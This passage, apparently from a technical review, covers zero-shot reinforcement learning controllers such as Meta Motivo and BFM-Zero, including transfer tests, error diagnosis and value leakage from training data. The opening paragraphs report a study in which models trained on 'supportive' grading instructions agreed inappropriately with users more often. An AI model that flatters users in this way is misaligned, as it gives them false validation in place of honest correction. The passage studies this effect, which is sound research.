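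Style and substance are harder to separate than this suggests, because a user who asks only for a supportive tone may also get less correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. A small model trained to score well on them agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than one trained on instructions that favoured the opposite value. However, the researchers had picked values likely to show this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

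Harm to others is a separate problem, because comparisons record only the user's opinion. Suppose Noor asks for product descriptions and keeps choosing the ones that leave out a defect. The weights will describe her choices accurately, but the customers harmed by the defect had no say in them. Errors in the weights may add to the risk. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that personal rewards are learned from limited, narrow feedback, so a model can more easily find answers that score well but aren't what the user wants.

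Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. If these are ordinary features, other features can outweigh them, and a user who keeps choosing misleading answers may even get a negative weight on factuality. *One Adapts to Any* suggests filtering the output with a shared safety model instead. With best-of-n, the software would first remove every answer that fails the filter and then rank the rest by φ · w, so no set of weights could bring back a rejected answer. The filter pools many people's judgements, and people will disagree about what it should remove. Gârbacea proposes setting the filter's limits through open deliberation, with procedures for contesting them.

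## Measuring how well one model serves many objectives

Weights that predict a person's choices are useful only if a controller can act on them, and a controller that works well for one person may work poorly for another. A *transfer test* measures how often this happens. The developer trains the shared model once, gives it objectives not used in training, and compares its result on each one with that of a *specialist*, an agent trained only on that objective.

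### Designing the test

The developer should choose the test objectives only after freezing the model, or have somebody else choose them. Otherwise the features can end up encoding those objectives, as they did for the simulated arm whose features included the distances to its test targets. Tuning can also adapt the model to the test objectives, as when a developer adjusts the learning rate after looking at the walking score. Touati and colleagues limited this by tuning their settings on one simulated body with one dataset and reusing most of them elsewhere.

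The specialist can train on the same log as the shared model, with rewards attached, or it can practise freely. Suppose the driverless car's log contains so few trips by the bypass that both the shared model and a specialist trained on the log send Karl down the café road, which is worth 2 to him. The shared model scores 100% against this specialist, but 50% against one that practises freely and finds the bypass, which is worth 4. Karl cares about the second figure, but the developer needs both to see that the shortfall comes from missing data in the log.

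These percentages are *normalised scores*, the shared model's result divided by the specialist's, so a weak specialist inflates them. In one of the datasets Touati and colleagues used, the specialist did badly on every task for a four-legged robot, and dividing by its low scores pushed one method artificially far up the ranking.

The ratio also depends on where a person sets the zero point of their rewards. If Karl adds 4 to the reward of every state, the bypass is still his best route, but both routes gain 8 in value because the discounted visits sum to 2. The café road now scores 10/12, or 83%, instead of 50%. The developer can remove this effect by subtracting the value of a simple reference policy from both the numerator and the denominator. A coin flip between the roads is worth 3 to Karl before the change and 11 after it, so the café road scores −100% both times, where a negative score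 means that the car serves Karl worse than a coin flip would.

A mean over objectives can hide failure on some of them. Touati and colleagues adapted a goal-reaching method to ordinary rewards and tested it in four simulated worlds, where it averaged 41%. It scored 84% in a maze, where the tasks were to reach places, and 62% on a four-legged robot, but only 17% on a two-legged walker and 2% on a running cheetah. The developer should therefore report the worst-served objective beside the mean. The lowest of many noisy scores is low partly by chance, so that objective is worth retesting with new random seeds.

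### The 2023 comparison

In 2023, Touati and colleagues completed the first systematic comparison of this kind. They tested forward-backward representations and ten ways of learning the basic features for successor features. The 13 tasks were four movements for each of the three bodies, plus reaching 20 places in the maze, which counted as one task. The training data came from three exploration methods. After training, each model received 10,000 scored states for each movement task, or the goal itself in the maze. The researchers measured the models against a specialist trained on the same data with TD3, an ordinary algorithm.

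Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of the specialist's score. Successor features with *Laplacian features* came second with 74%. Training makes these features similar for consecutive states while keeping them uncorrelated with one another over the whole log. They therefore vary slowly along a trip, like the clock positions of the tram stops. The table gives raw scores out of 1,000 on four of the tasks, using data from random network distillation. It leaves out one method that did poorly and could train only on data it had collected itself.

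| What the features are trained to do | Maze | Walker, walking | Cheetah, walking | Four-legged robot, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a random network) | 9 | 152 | 289 | 586 |
| Reconstruct the state | 4 | 457 | 337 | 486 |
| Reveal which action the agent took | 4 | 518 | 401 | 90 |
| Predict the next state | 8 | 607 | 286 | 552 |
| Predict the next state's features | 8 | 30 | 567 | 527 |
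| Recognise states from the same trip | 736 | 53 | 622 | 210 |
| Approximate one-step transitions | 759 | 818 | 29 | 310 |
| Approximate the successor measure of the logged behaviour | 532 | 853 | 446 | 516 |
| Vary slowly (Laplacian) | 707 | 748 | 330 | 410 |
| Forward-backward | 710 | 760 | 827 | 528 |

Each of the first seven methods scored below 100 on at least one task. The eighth did well on this dataset, but its maze score fell to 145 and 134 on the other two. On those two datasets, Laplacian features scored 432 and 571 in the maze, and forward-backward representations scored 410 and 326.

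Features that describe a state well can still be poor for expressing objectives. In the maze, a network trained to reconstruct the agent's position needs to learn only its two coordinates. A weighted sum of those coordinates keeps rising in one direction, so it can express "go north-east" but not "stop at this spot". Methods that reconstructed states or predicted the next state did no better in the maze, on average, than random features.

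On the four-legged robot, random features had the highest walking score. A task that untrained features can solve is a weak test of trained ones, so a transfer test should include a random network for comparison. Touati and colleagues also point out that their environments were small and deterministic, so the ranking may not hold where actions have uncertain effects.

### Meta Motivo: adding imitation

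A humanoid body is much harder to control than these. It falls over easily, so exploration without a reward yields few useful movements, and most random task vectors represent behaviour nobody would want. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) addressed this by adding imitation of people to forward-backward training. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained Meta Motivo, a controller for a simulated humanoid, using 29 hours of motion capture in 8,902 recordings. The recordings show how people moved but contain no actions that the robot could copy.

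The algorithm first turns a short piece of a recording into a task vector z by averaging B over its states, which is also how a user would enter a demonstration. A second network, the *discriminator* D, then looks at a state together with a task vector and estimates the probability that the pair came from the recordings and not from the robot's own practice. The robot receives the reward

log( D(s, z) / (1 − D(s, z)) ).

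If a pair is four times as common in the recordings as in the robot's practice, the ideal D is 0.8 and the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If it is four times as common in practice, the reward is −1.4. A further network Q learns the discounted total of these rewards, and the policy for z maximises

F(s, a, z) · z + α Q(s, a, z),

where α sets the strength of the imitation.

The discriminator must receive z as well as the state. If it received only states, the robot could satisfy it by matching how often each posture appears across all the recordings, even if it crouched when z came from a recording of walking. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed z from the discriminator's input, the robot followed recorded motions less well, though its reward scores hardly changed. Leaving F · z out of the policy's training worsened both motion tracking and reward scores, so the controller does more than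 imitate.

The recordings also influence which objectives the robot practises. During training, 60% of the task vectors come from recordings, 20% from poses the robot reached in practice and 20% from a random draw. Human movement therefore influences training through both the imitation reward and the invented objectives.

### What Meta Motivo can and cannot do

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the controller on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and recorded motions to track, including 990 kept out of training. They trained a separate specialist for each reward, pose and motion. The table gives normalised scores for the original model, with 25 million parameters, and a later one with 288 million.

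| Test | Original model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Return on 45 rewards | 61% | 72% |
| Closeness to 50 poses | 69% | 84% |
| Share of the 50 poses reached | 48% | 67% |
| Unseen motions followed step by step | 88% | 89% |
| Similarity to unseen motions when timing matters less | 80% | 96% |

The paper summarizes the original model's results as 73.4% of specialist performance, which is an average of seven figures, four of them for tracking. Giving rewards, poses and tracking equal weight would lower the average to about 68%.

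The original model's median score over the 45 rewards was 73%, above the mean of 61% because it did very badly on a few objectives. It scored below half of the specialist's return on sixteen rewards and below 10% on six. Its lowest score was 1%, for spinning the body about one axis. Similar requests could have very different results. The robot scored 90% for holding a crawling posture face down, but 8% for crawling forward at the same height.

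Results also depended on the training run. For the reward that asks the robot to hold both hands at medium height, the average return over five runs was 87, with a standard deviation of 98. One copy of the model might serve a user with this objective well and another might serve them badly, even though the developers trained both the same way. The specialist's figure for each reward is the best of five runs, while Meta Motivo's is the average of five, so the comparison somewhat understates how well the shared model does.

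Results vary even more across the 50 poses. Meta Motivo reached a T-pose and a medium crouch every time, but its success rate was zero on 16 poses, most of which involve sitting, lying or supporting the body on the hands. The specialist failed completely on only one of these. The researchers had taken 38 of the 50 poses from the training recordings, so these were not new to the system. The results also depend on the measure. Sitting with hands on legs had a success rate of zero but a closeness score of 0.59, because the closeness score gives partial credit for getting near the pose, which the robot often did.

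Part of the shortfall comes from the step that turns a reward into a task vector, since BLS raised scores on a simulated humanoid without retraining the controller. Many of the 45 rewards also include a penalty for forceful actions, which the task vector cannot include because B describes only states. Tirinzoni and colleagues relied on the imitation term to keep the movements gentle, so a user could not ask the robot to move with even less effort.

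### Twelve seconds or half an hour

The shared model saves time mainly when a new objective arrives. Meta Motivo takes about 12 seconds to handle a new reward and act on it for 300 steps, or ten seconds of movement. Scoring stored states takes seven seconds, computing the task vector takes three, and running the policy takes two. The scoring and the task vector computation are needed only once per objective.

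A planner that used the true simulator earned about 18% more reward than Meta Motivo but took at least 30 minutes for the same 300 steps. Diffuser, which plans by generating whole sequences of movement, took about five hours and earned about half as much as Meta Motivo. When Tirinzoni and colleagues gave the first planner a learned model instead of the simulator, it scored 3% of the specialist's return on nine standing and walking tasks, probably because it tried actions unlike those in the data and the model's errors accumulated. Planning therefore beat Meta Motivo only with a perfect model of the world, which a physical robot does not have.

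### When the lower score looks better

Fifty people watched clips of Meta Motivo and the specialists attempting the same tasks, and judged whether each had succeeded and which looked more natural. On the reward tasks, they found the two about equally successful, although the specialists had earned much more reward. They thought Meta Motivo looked more natural in 83% of cases and the specialist in 4%. For the poses, the figures were 69% and 6%.

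A likely explanation is that the written rewards left out much of what people want. A reward for moving forward at a certain speed does not specify the gait, so a specialist can lurch or flail if that earns slightly more reward. Meta Motivo fills in such details with habits it learned from the recordings. The score of 61% measures success only by the written reward, so it understates how satisfied many users would be.

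These habits are also a clear case of value leakage, because they come from the recorded people, not the user. They help a user who wants the robot to move like a person, but may hinder one who wants an unusual movement. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the controller struggles with tasks that differ greatly from the recorded movements, especially tasks on the ground.

### Handling objects

Meta Motivo receives information only about its own body, so a user can't ask it to fetch anything, and it exists only in simulation. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists seven forward-backward models, of which only BFM-Zero had run on a physical humanoid.

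*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to moving boxes. It added the box's position, speed and contact with the robot's hands to the state, so F and B also predict what happens to the box. It kept a discriminator, which now compares the robot with recordings that include people handling boxes, and added rewards for smooth control.

Han and colleagues also changed how the policy receives its instructions. Averaging B over the next eight recorded states blurs the order of events, which matters when a hand has to touch a box before lifting it. They therefore also trained the policy to head for the next state and the state eight steps ahead, as separate targets. This raised the success rate in an ablation test from 51.0% to 94.3%.

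Simulated trials counted as successes if the box ended within 20 cm of its target. A single I-BFM policy succeeded in 94.3% of carrying trials, 75.0% of pushing trials and 70.0% of kicking trials. The strongest competing method, which plans a sequence of contacts, succeeded in 92.7%, 42.0% and 1.3%. The gap was widest when the experimenters knocked the robot over halfway through carrying. I-BFM still succeeded in 89.3% of those trials, compared with 1.3% for the competing method. The same I-BFM policy also carried, pushed and kicked a light box on a physical Unitree G1 robot.

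I-BFM is weaker evidence than Meta Motivo that a shared model can serve new objectives, because its training recordings already included carrying, pushing and kicking. The newest element was carrying a box to a different height, which nearly every trial of the carrying test required and no recording showed. Han and colleagues compared their policy with other systems but did not train a specialist for each reward, so we don't know how much performance is lost by sharing one model.

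Writing the objectives also required expertise. For carrying a box, the researchers wrote separate rewards for stages such as approaching, lifting, transporting and lowering it. Software then switched between the resulting task vectors based on distance, contact and progress. A customer who wanted a box turned upside down would probably need an engineer to write more rewards.

### From many tasks to many people

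One controller can thus carry out dozens of separate objectives without retraining, and on most of them it earns more than half the reward a specialist earns. How well it would serve a population also depends on how often people want each objective. Meta Motivo averaged 87% of the specialists' reward on the ten tasks for standing and walking upright, but 48% on the eight for crawling. The overall mean of 61% would therefore understate its usefulness if nearly every customer wants a robot that walks, and overstate it for a customer who needs one that crawls through pipes.

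In each of these tests, the robot had only one objective to serve. But Noor and Tomas live on the same street, and a single delivery robot can follow only one policy at a time. We can take three of the outcomes from the earlier example and divide each person's value for each outcome by the value of that person's best outcome. Doing nothing is worth zero to both of them, so zero is a sensible baseline for these ratios.

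| Parcels and noise events | Noor | Tomas | Mean | Worse-served person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 6 and 3 | 64% | 75% | 70% | 64% |
| 5 and 1 | 57% | 100% | 79% | 57% |

A standard transfer test would give the robot Noor's objective and then Tomas's, and the robot would score 100% on both. When Noor and Tomas share the robot, maximising their mean score leads to five parcels and one noise event, while maximising the score of the worse-served person leads to six parcels and three noise events. The shared model can predict all three outcomes but provides no basis for choosing among them. A test for this situation should score every policy by the objectives of everyone it affects, including people who never gave the robot an instruction.

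The tests also assume that people state their objectives perfectly. The 45 rewards were computer code, which scored 100,000 stored states without errors or inconsistency. A developer can check how much this matters by degrading the scores from a known reward before entering them. For example, software could reverse a tenth of the scores, round the rest to "good" or "bad", or keep only 30 of them, and then evaluate the resulting policy with the original reward. This requires no volunteers and would show which objectives still produce good policies when the scoring is careless.

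Spoiled rewards cannot reproduce the mistakes of someone who doesn't think to mention noise, so the test needs real users. Each user could enter an objective in the ordinary way and then watch two unlabelled clips, one of the robot following that objective and one of it following another user's. If users pick the clip made for them only about half the time, the system isn't tailoring the robot's behaviour to them, however high its normalised scores. Meta Motivo's raters compared a shared model with specialists, but on tasks that the researchers had written.

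## Finding the cause when an objective is served badly

Before looking for a cause, a developer has to notice that someone is badly served, which summary scores can hide. Suppose a controller earns 80% of a specialist's reward for nine people and nothing for three. The mean is 60%. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) combines scores across tasks with the *interquartile mean*, which drops the highest and lowest quarter and averages the rest. Here it would give 80%, because the three people who get nothing are the lowest quarter. Dropping extremes makes sense for random seeds, where a very bad run may be a fluke, but here it removes the people the developer needs to find, so diagnosis should start from each person's score.

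### Four numbers to compare

For each badly served person, the developer can run the robot repeatedly and compare four values: the reward the model predicted, the robot's actual reward under the fitted weights, its actual reward under the person's own scores, and the reward that a specialist trained on the same log earns under those scores.

| Person | Predicted | Earned, fitted weights | Earned, own scores | Specialist, own scores | Likely cause |
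|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Imperfect learning |
| Vera | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 | An objective the features cannot express |
| Noor | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8.4 | Too few policies to choose from |

For Tomas, the model predicted one noise event and the robot caused three. For Vera, the robot did what the model predicted, but the fitted weights leave out battery wear. For Noor, the first three numbers agree, but the robot has stored only a quiet policy, though a better one exists. If the specialist does badly too, the problem is probably in the log or the recorded state, and changing the shared model won't help much.

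These causes match the three terms in the bound by Di Ventura and colleagues:

value lost ≤ C₁ × inference error + C₂ × reward error + C₃ × approximation error,

where the C's are constants. *Inference error* comes from an incomplete search for the policy, *reward error* from misrepresenting the objective, and *approximation error* from imperfect learning. Some methods remove a term by design.

| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
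|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with GPI | Distance from the person's weights to the nearest stored policy's | Gap between the reward and the weighted sum | Errors in the stored ψ |
| Universal successor features | None | The same gap | Errors in ψ for the person's weights |
| Forward-backward representations | The part of the successor measure that F · B cannot represent | None | Errors in the learned F and B |
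| Goal-conditioned policies and functional reward encoding | None | Different rewards that get the same code | Errors in the values learned for that code |

"None" can mislead for forward-backward representations. They have no separate reward error, but if B has too few dimensions to represent battery wear, Vera's loss appears as inference error.

Di Ventura and colleagues measured all three errors in Four Rooms, a grid of 104 squares, small enough to calculate the right answers. The basic features marked blocks of squares, so more features meant smaller blocks. Once every square had its own block, successor features could express any reward, so the reward error vanished. But GPI's inference error grew, because the same few stored policies had to cover a larger range of weights. Universal successor features avoided that error but had a much larger approximation error, which also grew with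 the number of features. For forward-backward representations, extra dimensions reduced the inference error but increased the approximation error. The total error was similar for all three methods. Adding a feature for Vera may therefore make the robot worse for Noor, unless the developer also stores more policies or trains for longer.

Unusual weights also cause different kinds of error in different systems. They cause inference error with GPI, because no stored policy closely fits them, and approximation error with the other two methods, because the model has to generalise far from its training objectives.

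### Testing the three causes

To test for reward error, the developer can fit the weights on half of the scored states and compare the fitted scores with the real ones on the other half. If the errors cluster in one kind of state, such as steep paths, a feature is probably missing. The task vector may also be the problem, since least squares can choose a poor one even when the features are adequate. Tu and colleagues' method changes the vector but not the features, predictions or policy, so any improvement shows that the vector was part of the problem.

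If the features are the cause, the developer can record the missing quantity and learn its totals. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that a developer who knows which tasks are likely should optimise the features for those tasks, which forward-backward training does not do. It also finds that skills learned by optimising for likely tasks tend to become overspecialised.

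To test whether the store has too few policies, the developer can train one more policy on Noor's weights and add it. If her value rises from 5.4 towards 8.4, the developer has found the cause and fixed it. But the model may also have undervalued a good action, so that the robot never tries it. To check this, the developer can make the robot start with the specialist's action, continue with the stored policy, and compare the result with the prediction.

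To check for approximation error, the developer should compare predicted values rather than predicted features. In Four Rooms, several shortest routes to a goal pass through different squares, so two correct models can have different ψ. Steier suggests fitting values to data from a random policy and checking the Bellman equation on held-out transitions, which requires no new trips. If the errors grow with the horizon, a weighted sum of the features is too simple to predict the values. The usual remedies are richer features, more data, or more training near the person's weights.

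### Actions missing from the log

The bound includes the size of the approximation error but not its source. A common source is actions missing from the log, like the leftward moves removed from the maze data. If the estimate for such an action is too high, no data corrects it, and the error spreads to earlier states. The symptom is a high predicted value with a low return.

The penalty that Jeen and colleagues used to fix this in the maze is, apart from a term that keeps the penalised actions varied,

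α × (average F · z for actions the model rates highly − average F · z for logged actions),

averaged over random task vectors, so it covers every objective the model trains on. A second version penalises predicted visits, F · B, instead of values. It treats an untried action as unlikely to lead anywhere.

The researchers trained agents on 100,000 moves from each of three exploration methods and tested them on 17 tasks. The ordinary method scored 99, the version that penalises visits scored 136, and the version that penalises values scored 148. Both versions with penalties also beat a similarly cautious agent trained on each task's real rewards. The gains were largest on data from random network distillation. On 100,000 moves from random actions, almost every method did badly, because the penalty cannot supply information missing from the data.

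On the full datasets, Jeen and colleagues found no loss from the penalties, with scores of 267 and 271 against 256 without them. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found that penalising values on full datasets gave a lower score than the ordinary method in all eight comparisons on the walker and the four-legged robot, though many of the differences were within the variation between runs. A developer with a broad log should therefore train with and without the penalty before adopting it.

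The same paper describes a symptom that developers can check for without a reward. F · B estimates discounted visits, which cannot be negative, but the learned values were often negative and many were enormous. Penalising visits only partly corrected this. The average of F · B over the log should also equal the total number of discounted visits, 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 for γ = 0.98.

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues' own method, BREEZE, keeps unlogged actions out of its value target by learning a value V from logged actions only. It penalises an estimate that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high, so V approaches the value of the best logged action. The policy learns to imitate logged actions, with more weight on those whose value exceeds V. At each decision, the policy proposes several actions and the robot takes the one with the highest F · z. BREEZE also uses more expressive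 networks for F and B, whereas enlarging the original networks brought no measurable gain.

With 100,000 moves from random network distillation, BREEZE scored 525 on the walker, compared with 264 for the ordinary method and 350 for the method with penalised values. It had the best score on 11 of 12 small datasets. On the twelfth, with the four-legged robot, it scored 181 and the ordinary method scored 198, although both scores varied widely between runs. BREEZE's policy also takes more computation to run.

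The other remedy is to collect the missing experience, for example by exploring where several copies of F disagree. Jeen trained an existing model further on a better dataset and found that it did no better than a new model trained from scratch. A developer who has gathered more trips should therefore retrain from scratch.

### Policies that all behave alike

Sometimes a controller accepts every objective but behaves nearly the same way for all of them. To detect this, the developer can choose twenty dissimilar objectives, run the policy for each, and score every run on all twenty. The policy for an objective should usually score best on that objective. If all twenty policies score about the same on each objective, training has collapsed them into a few behaviours.

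Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, trace this partly to the random task vectors used in training. For a random vector of length one, they prove that the variance of returns across policies is on average

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d,

where the λ's sum to the total variance of the policies' discounted feature totals. Suppose the robot's possible behaviours differ in only two directions, with a variance of 1 in each. With two features, the average variance of returns is 1. With 100 features, it is 0.02, so the typical difference between a good policy and a bad one shrinks from 1 to about 0.14 and training noise can hide it. (If the extra features captured new differences in behaviour, the variance would not shrink like this.)

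Their remedy is to take the training vectors from the log. The algorithm picks a random stretch of a recorded trip, adds up its discounted features and rescales the total to length one. This improved scores by 20% on average across several environments and methods. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes a version for forward-backward models. This version learns F and B in the usual way and then trains a new policy on the extracted vectors, so a developer can keep the learned features.

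The new training objectives resemble what the log already contains. Bendib and colleagues argue that this suits test tasks, which are usually physically plausible movements. It suits Karl less well, because his log has 990 trips by the café road and 10 by the bypass. If the algorithm is equally likely to sample any trip, only 1% of the training objectives will come from the bypass.

### Hidden state

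All these methods assume that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. Suppose a gate on the delivery route is sometimes locked and the robot's sensors cannot detect this from a distance. The same action in the same recorded state can have different results, and the model learns their average. The developer can test for this by training two predictors of the next state, one that receives only the current observation and one that also receives the last few observations and actions. If the second predictor is clearly more accurate, the recorded state is incomplete.

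Jeen separates two failures in forward-backward models. If F and the policy receive incomplete observations, the robot misidentifies its state. If B receives them, the software misidentifies the user's task, because it computes the task vector from B. In a simulator, the developer can tell which failure matters more by giving the full state to F and the policy but not to B, and then to B but not to F and the policy.

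Jeen tested three simulated bodies, adding noise to the observations or deleting 20% of them at random. In five of the six cases, the ordinary forward-backward model scored less than half of what it achieved with the full state. The remedy was to put a *recurrent network*, which summarises the last 32 observations and actions, in front of F, B and the policy. On the cheetah and the four-legged robot, this worked better than supplying the last four observations, and on the walker the two were about level. Supplying the last four observations made the cheetah perform worse than it did with no memory. Newer kinds of memory network did not help, and training collapsed when both F and B used them.

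### A world that differs from training

The locked gate changes from trip to trip, but sometimes a whole environment differs from those in the log. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained forward-backward models on mazes with different walls and on a simulated ant in different winds. The models averaged the futures from all these environments and produced the same policy for almost all of them. In the mazes, they did no better than random actions.

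A useful test is to give the model a label for the environment it is in, as Bobrin and colleagues did for each training environment. They also trained a network that takes a short trajectory without rewards and summarises the environment as a vector, which F receives along with the task vector. The best version also samples the practice task vectors near this summary vector, so that different environments use different task vectors.

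| Model | Mazes seen in training | New mazes | Winds seen in training | New winds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
| With a label for each environment | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| With a summary of a short trip | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

If adding a label that identifies the environment greatly improves the results in familiar environments, the model has enough capacity but lacks the information to identify the environment without the label. In a new environment, where the label doesn't help, the model can use a summary of an exploratory trip instead. The robot must make that trip first, and trips shorter than a full episode of 100 steps gave poor results.

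Milder changes do less harm. Jeen trained on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested on bodies with the usual values and with double those values. The ordinary model performed well at the usual values, which lie between the training values, but less well at double. Averaging probably works better for mass than for walls, because averaging a route to the left of a wall with one to the right may give a route straight into it.

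When the world changes after training, stored predictions can become wrong for everyone. Suppose the café enlarges its car park, so the driverless car always finds a space. The discounted visits from home by the café road change from 0.25 to 0.5 for the café and from 0.75 to 0.5 for the office. The value for Ines rises from 2.75 to 4.5, and the value for Karl falls from 2 to 0. The old table now gives the wrong value for every passenger except one who values the café and the office equally. Entering different weights doesn't fix this, because the error is in the predicted visits, which all passengers share.

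The developer can use the Bellman equation to locate the change. For each state on recent trips, the developer checks whether the stored visits equal one visit to that state plus γ times the stored visits from the next state. The two sides differ only at home, where an action now has a different effect. But in a larger town, as in the maze with the blocked corridor, the rows for states further back also need correcting, under every stored policy that uses the road.

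A planner stores only the chance that the car park is full. Once the developer changes that chance from one half to zero, the next plan is right for both Ines and Karl, without any change to their reward functions. Jeen makes a similar point about hidden state. In systems that model dynamics and reward separately, a memory in the dynamics model corrects mistakes about the state, and a memory in the reward model corrects mistakes about the task.

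Relearning the dynamics in a large learned model takes more than changing one number, but it can still be quick. Jeen built a planner for heating and cooling that needed only a short commissioning period to learn how a building responds, with no earlier data or simulator of that building. The planner cut annual emissions by about 30% compared with a rule-based controller, while keeping the occupants comfortable.

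## Values built into controllers by data and training

A controller can predict accurately, receive the right task vector and still do something its user did not ask for, because the developer's choices also affect its behaviour. Training without task rewards does not prevent this, because the developer still decides which behaviour to record, which features to keep, which invented objectives the controller is trained on and which extra terms to add to the training loss. Each of these decisions can cause value leakage.

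### What people recorded

Recordings limit a controller when they leave something out, but they can also work against a user who wants something they do contain. Many methods that learn from a log penalise a policy for departing from it. Ollivier uses a common form of this penalty in the analysis of successor features. For a single choice, the policy that maximises value minus the penalty picks each action with a probability proportional to

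π₀(a) × exp(Q(a)/T),

where π₀(a) is the share of the log in which the action occurs, Q(a) is its value to the user, and a higher T ties the policy more closely to the log.

In the driverless car's log, 99% of departures take the café road. Karl values that road at 2 and the bypass at 4. With T = 1, the car takes the bypass for him on only 7% of trips, even though its estimates of both values are correct. The two roads become equally likely for him only when T falls to about 0.44. Ines, who prefers the café road, gets it 99.8% of the time. The penalty guards against bad estimates for rare actions, but here it also makes Karl's route depend on earlier passengers' choices.

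The controller in *BFM-Zero*, which runs on the Unitree G1 humanoid, learned from 40 recordings of people moving, 2.4 hours in total. Its developers made recordings that the robot follows badly come up to 64 times as often in training as those it follows well, and they started 30% of practice episodes from a fall, so the robot gets a lot of practice at difficult recorded movements and at getting up. When they trained it on a different collection, 6.5 hours long, its average score on rewards fell, probably because the original recordings had more in common with the test tasks.

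The choice of data matters again when a user enters a reward, because the software has to pick which states to score. With the same trained controller, scoring states from the recordings gave better policies for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while scoring states from the robot's own practice gave better ones for turning, crouching and moving close to the ground.

### Which differences the features keep

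In *BFM-Zero*, the map B receives only the position and movement of the robot's own body, so a user cannot express a reward about a door or a cube. *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a depth camera to the same kind of controller but deliberately keeps terrain out of B. A request to raise an arm therefore produces the same task vector on stairs as on flat ground, and the robot adapts its steps by itself. However, a user cannot directly reward it for avoiding the stairs.

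Developers cannot easily avoid such choices by finding features that are good for any task. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) presents a way to train features for the best average result over a chosen distribution of tasks, and shows that different distributions lead to very different features.

Suppose a robot can go to any of ten places and stay there, but can keep only one feature. One candidate feature equals 1 at the first place, −1 at the second and 0 everywhere else. Another increases in steps of 1 across the ten places, from −4.5 to 4.5. In the table, the random rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

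| Feature | Average reward when every place has its own random reward | Success when one random place is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two places | 0.56 | 30% |
| Numbers all the places | 0.40 | 100% |

With random rewards, the robot can compare two places and go to the better one. Ollivier proves that a feature of this kind is the best single feature for such rewards. If nearby places have similar rewards, the best feature still compares two places, but the choice of places changes. But when the task is to reach one goal, eight of the ten goals give the same task vector, so the robot can find only one of those eight. Numbering the places gives every goal its own task vector, but it combines ten separate rewards into one number, from which the robot can learn little about any of them.

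This seems to conflict with the earlier result that the same features are best for three quite different families of rewards, but that result assumes that policies stay close to the logged behaviour. Under this assumption, Ollivier shows that the best features are the rewards for which the choice of action makes the most difference, relative to the size of the reward. A feature for battery wear would be included if the logged policy's possible actions differed greatly in wear. All three families also depend on the log, so a place that nobody visited is never a goal. The developer no longer has to guess which of the three families users' rewards will come from, but has to assume that users will want only small departures from what the log contains.

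Forward-backward representations are trained to predict where many policies lead, without specifying a distribution of tasks. Ollivier describes this as a different implicit assumption, "closer in spirit to a world model". With few dimensions, the representation serves people who care about large-scale differences better than people who care about fine detail. Good features therefore require a guess about future tasks whenever there are too few features to express every reward. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of task distributions, but says it is unclear how much this would help.

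### Which objectives the controller practises

Inventing rewards for training involves a similar guess. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that a method's ability to generalise depends critically on how its invented rewards cover the plausible tasks. Bendib and colleagues tested this by changing only the source of the task vectors used in policy training. Their method takes these vectors from stretches of recorded trips, so the controller practises as if somebody had wanted each recorded behaviour.

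| Source of practised objectives | Cheetah | Walker | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recorded trips | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Stretches of trips | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| A distribution fitted to the stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Computing objectives from whole trips worked badly for the four-legged robot because it has trouble recovering from a failure. Failed behaviour therefore dominated many of the trips, and the resulting objectives rewarded it, although nobody had chosen it as a goal.

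Bendib and colleagues also tried mixing random directions back in, which lowered scores in almost every case. However, they acknowledge that possible but rarely recorded behaviours may be under-represented. A developer with unusual users should therefore test those users' objectives before dropping random directions.

### The three terms in BFM-Zero

In the first three cases, preferences enter as a side effect of other decisions. *BFM-Zero* also adds some on purpose. Its policy maximises

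F · z + 0.05 Q_D + 0.02 Q_R.

The user supplies only z. Q_D is a human-style term, the discounted total of rewards from a discriminator like Meta Motivo's, which favours movements resembling the recordings. Q_R is a safety term, the discounted total of six penalties for joints reaching their limits (weight 10), rolling ankles (4), slipping feet (2), contact between parts of the body (1), badly oriented feet (0.4) and abrupt changes of action (0.1).

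The developers trained the controller in a simulator that varied the robot's mass, friction and other properties. On 24 rewards with a maximum of 500 points each, it averaged 222. An idealised version, which received the full state in a simulator without these variations, averaged 299. The controller did only 2% worse than the idealised version at following motions and 11% worse at reaching poses. In a different simulator, it averaged 207 on the rewards.

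The same controller then ran on a physical G1 without further training. It followed walks, dances and fighting moves, and responded to rewards for speed, wrist height and sitting. Adding two rewards together made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. Joint error averaged 1.14 over six motions, compared with 0.80 in the varied simulator. When someone pulled the robot to the ground while its task vector specified a T-pose, it stood up and returned to the pose. The task vector contained no instructions for standing up, and the developers partly attribute the robot's natural recovery to the style and safety terms.

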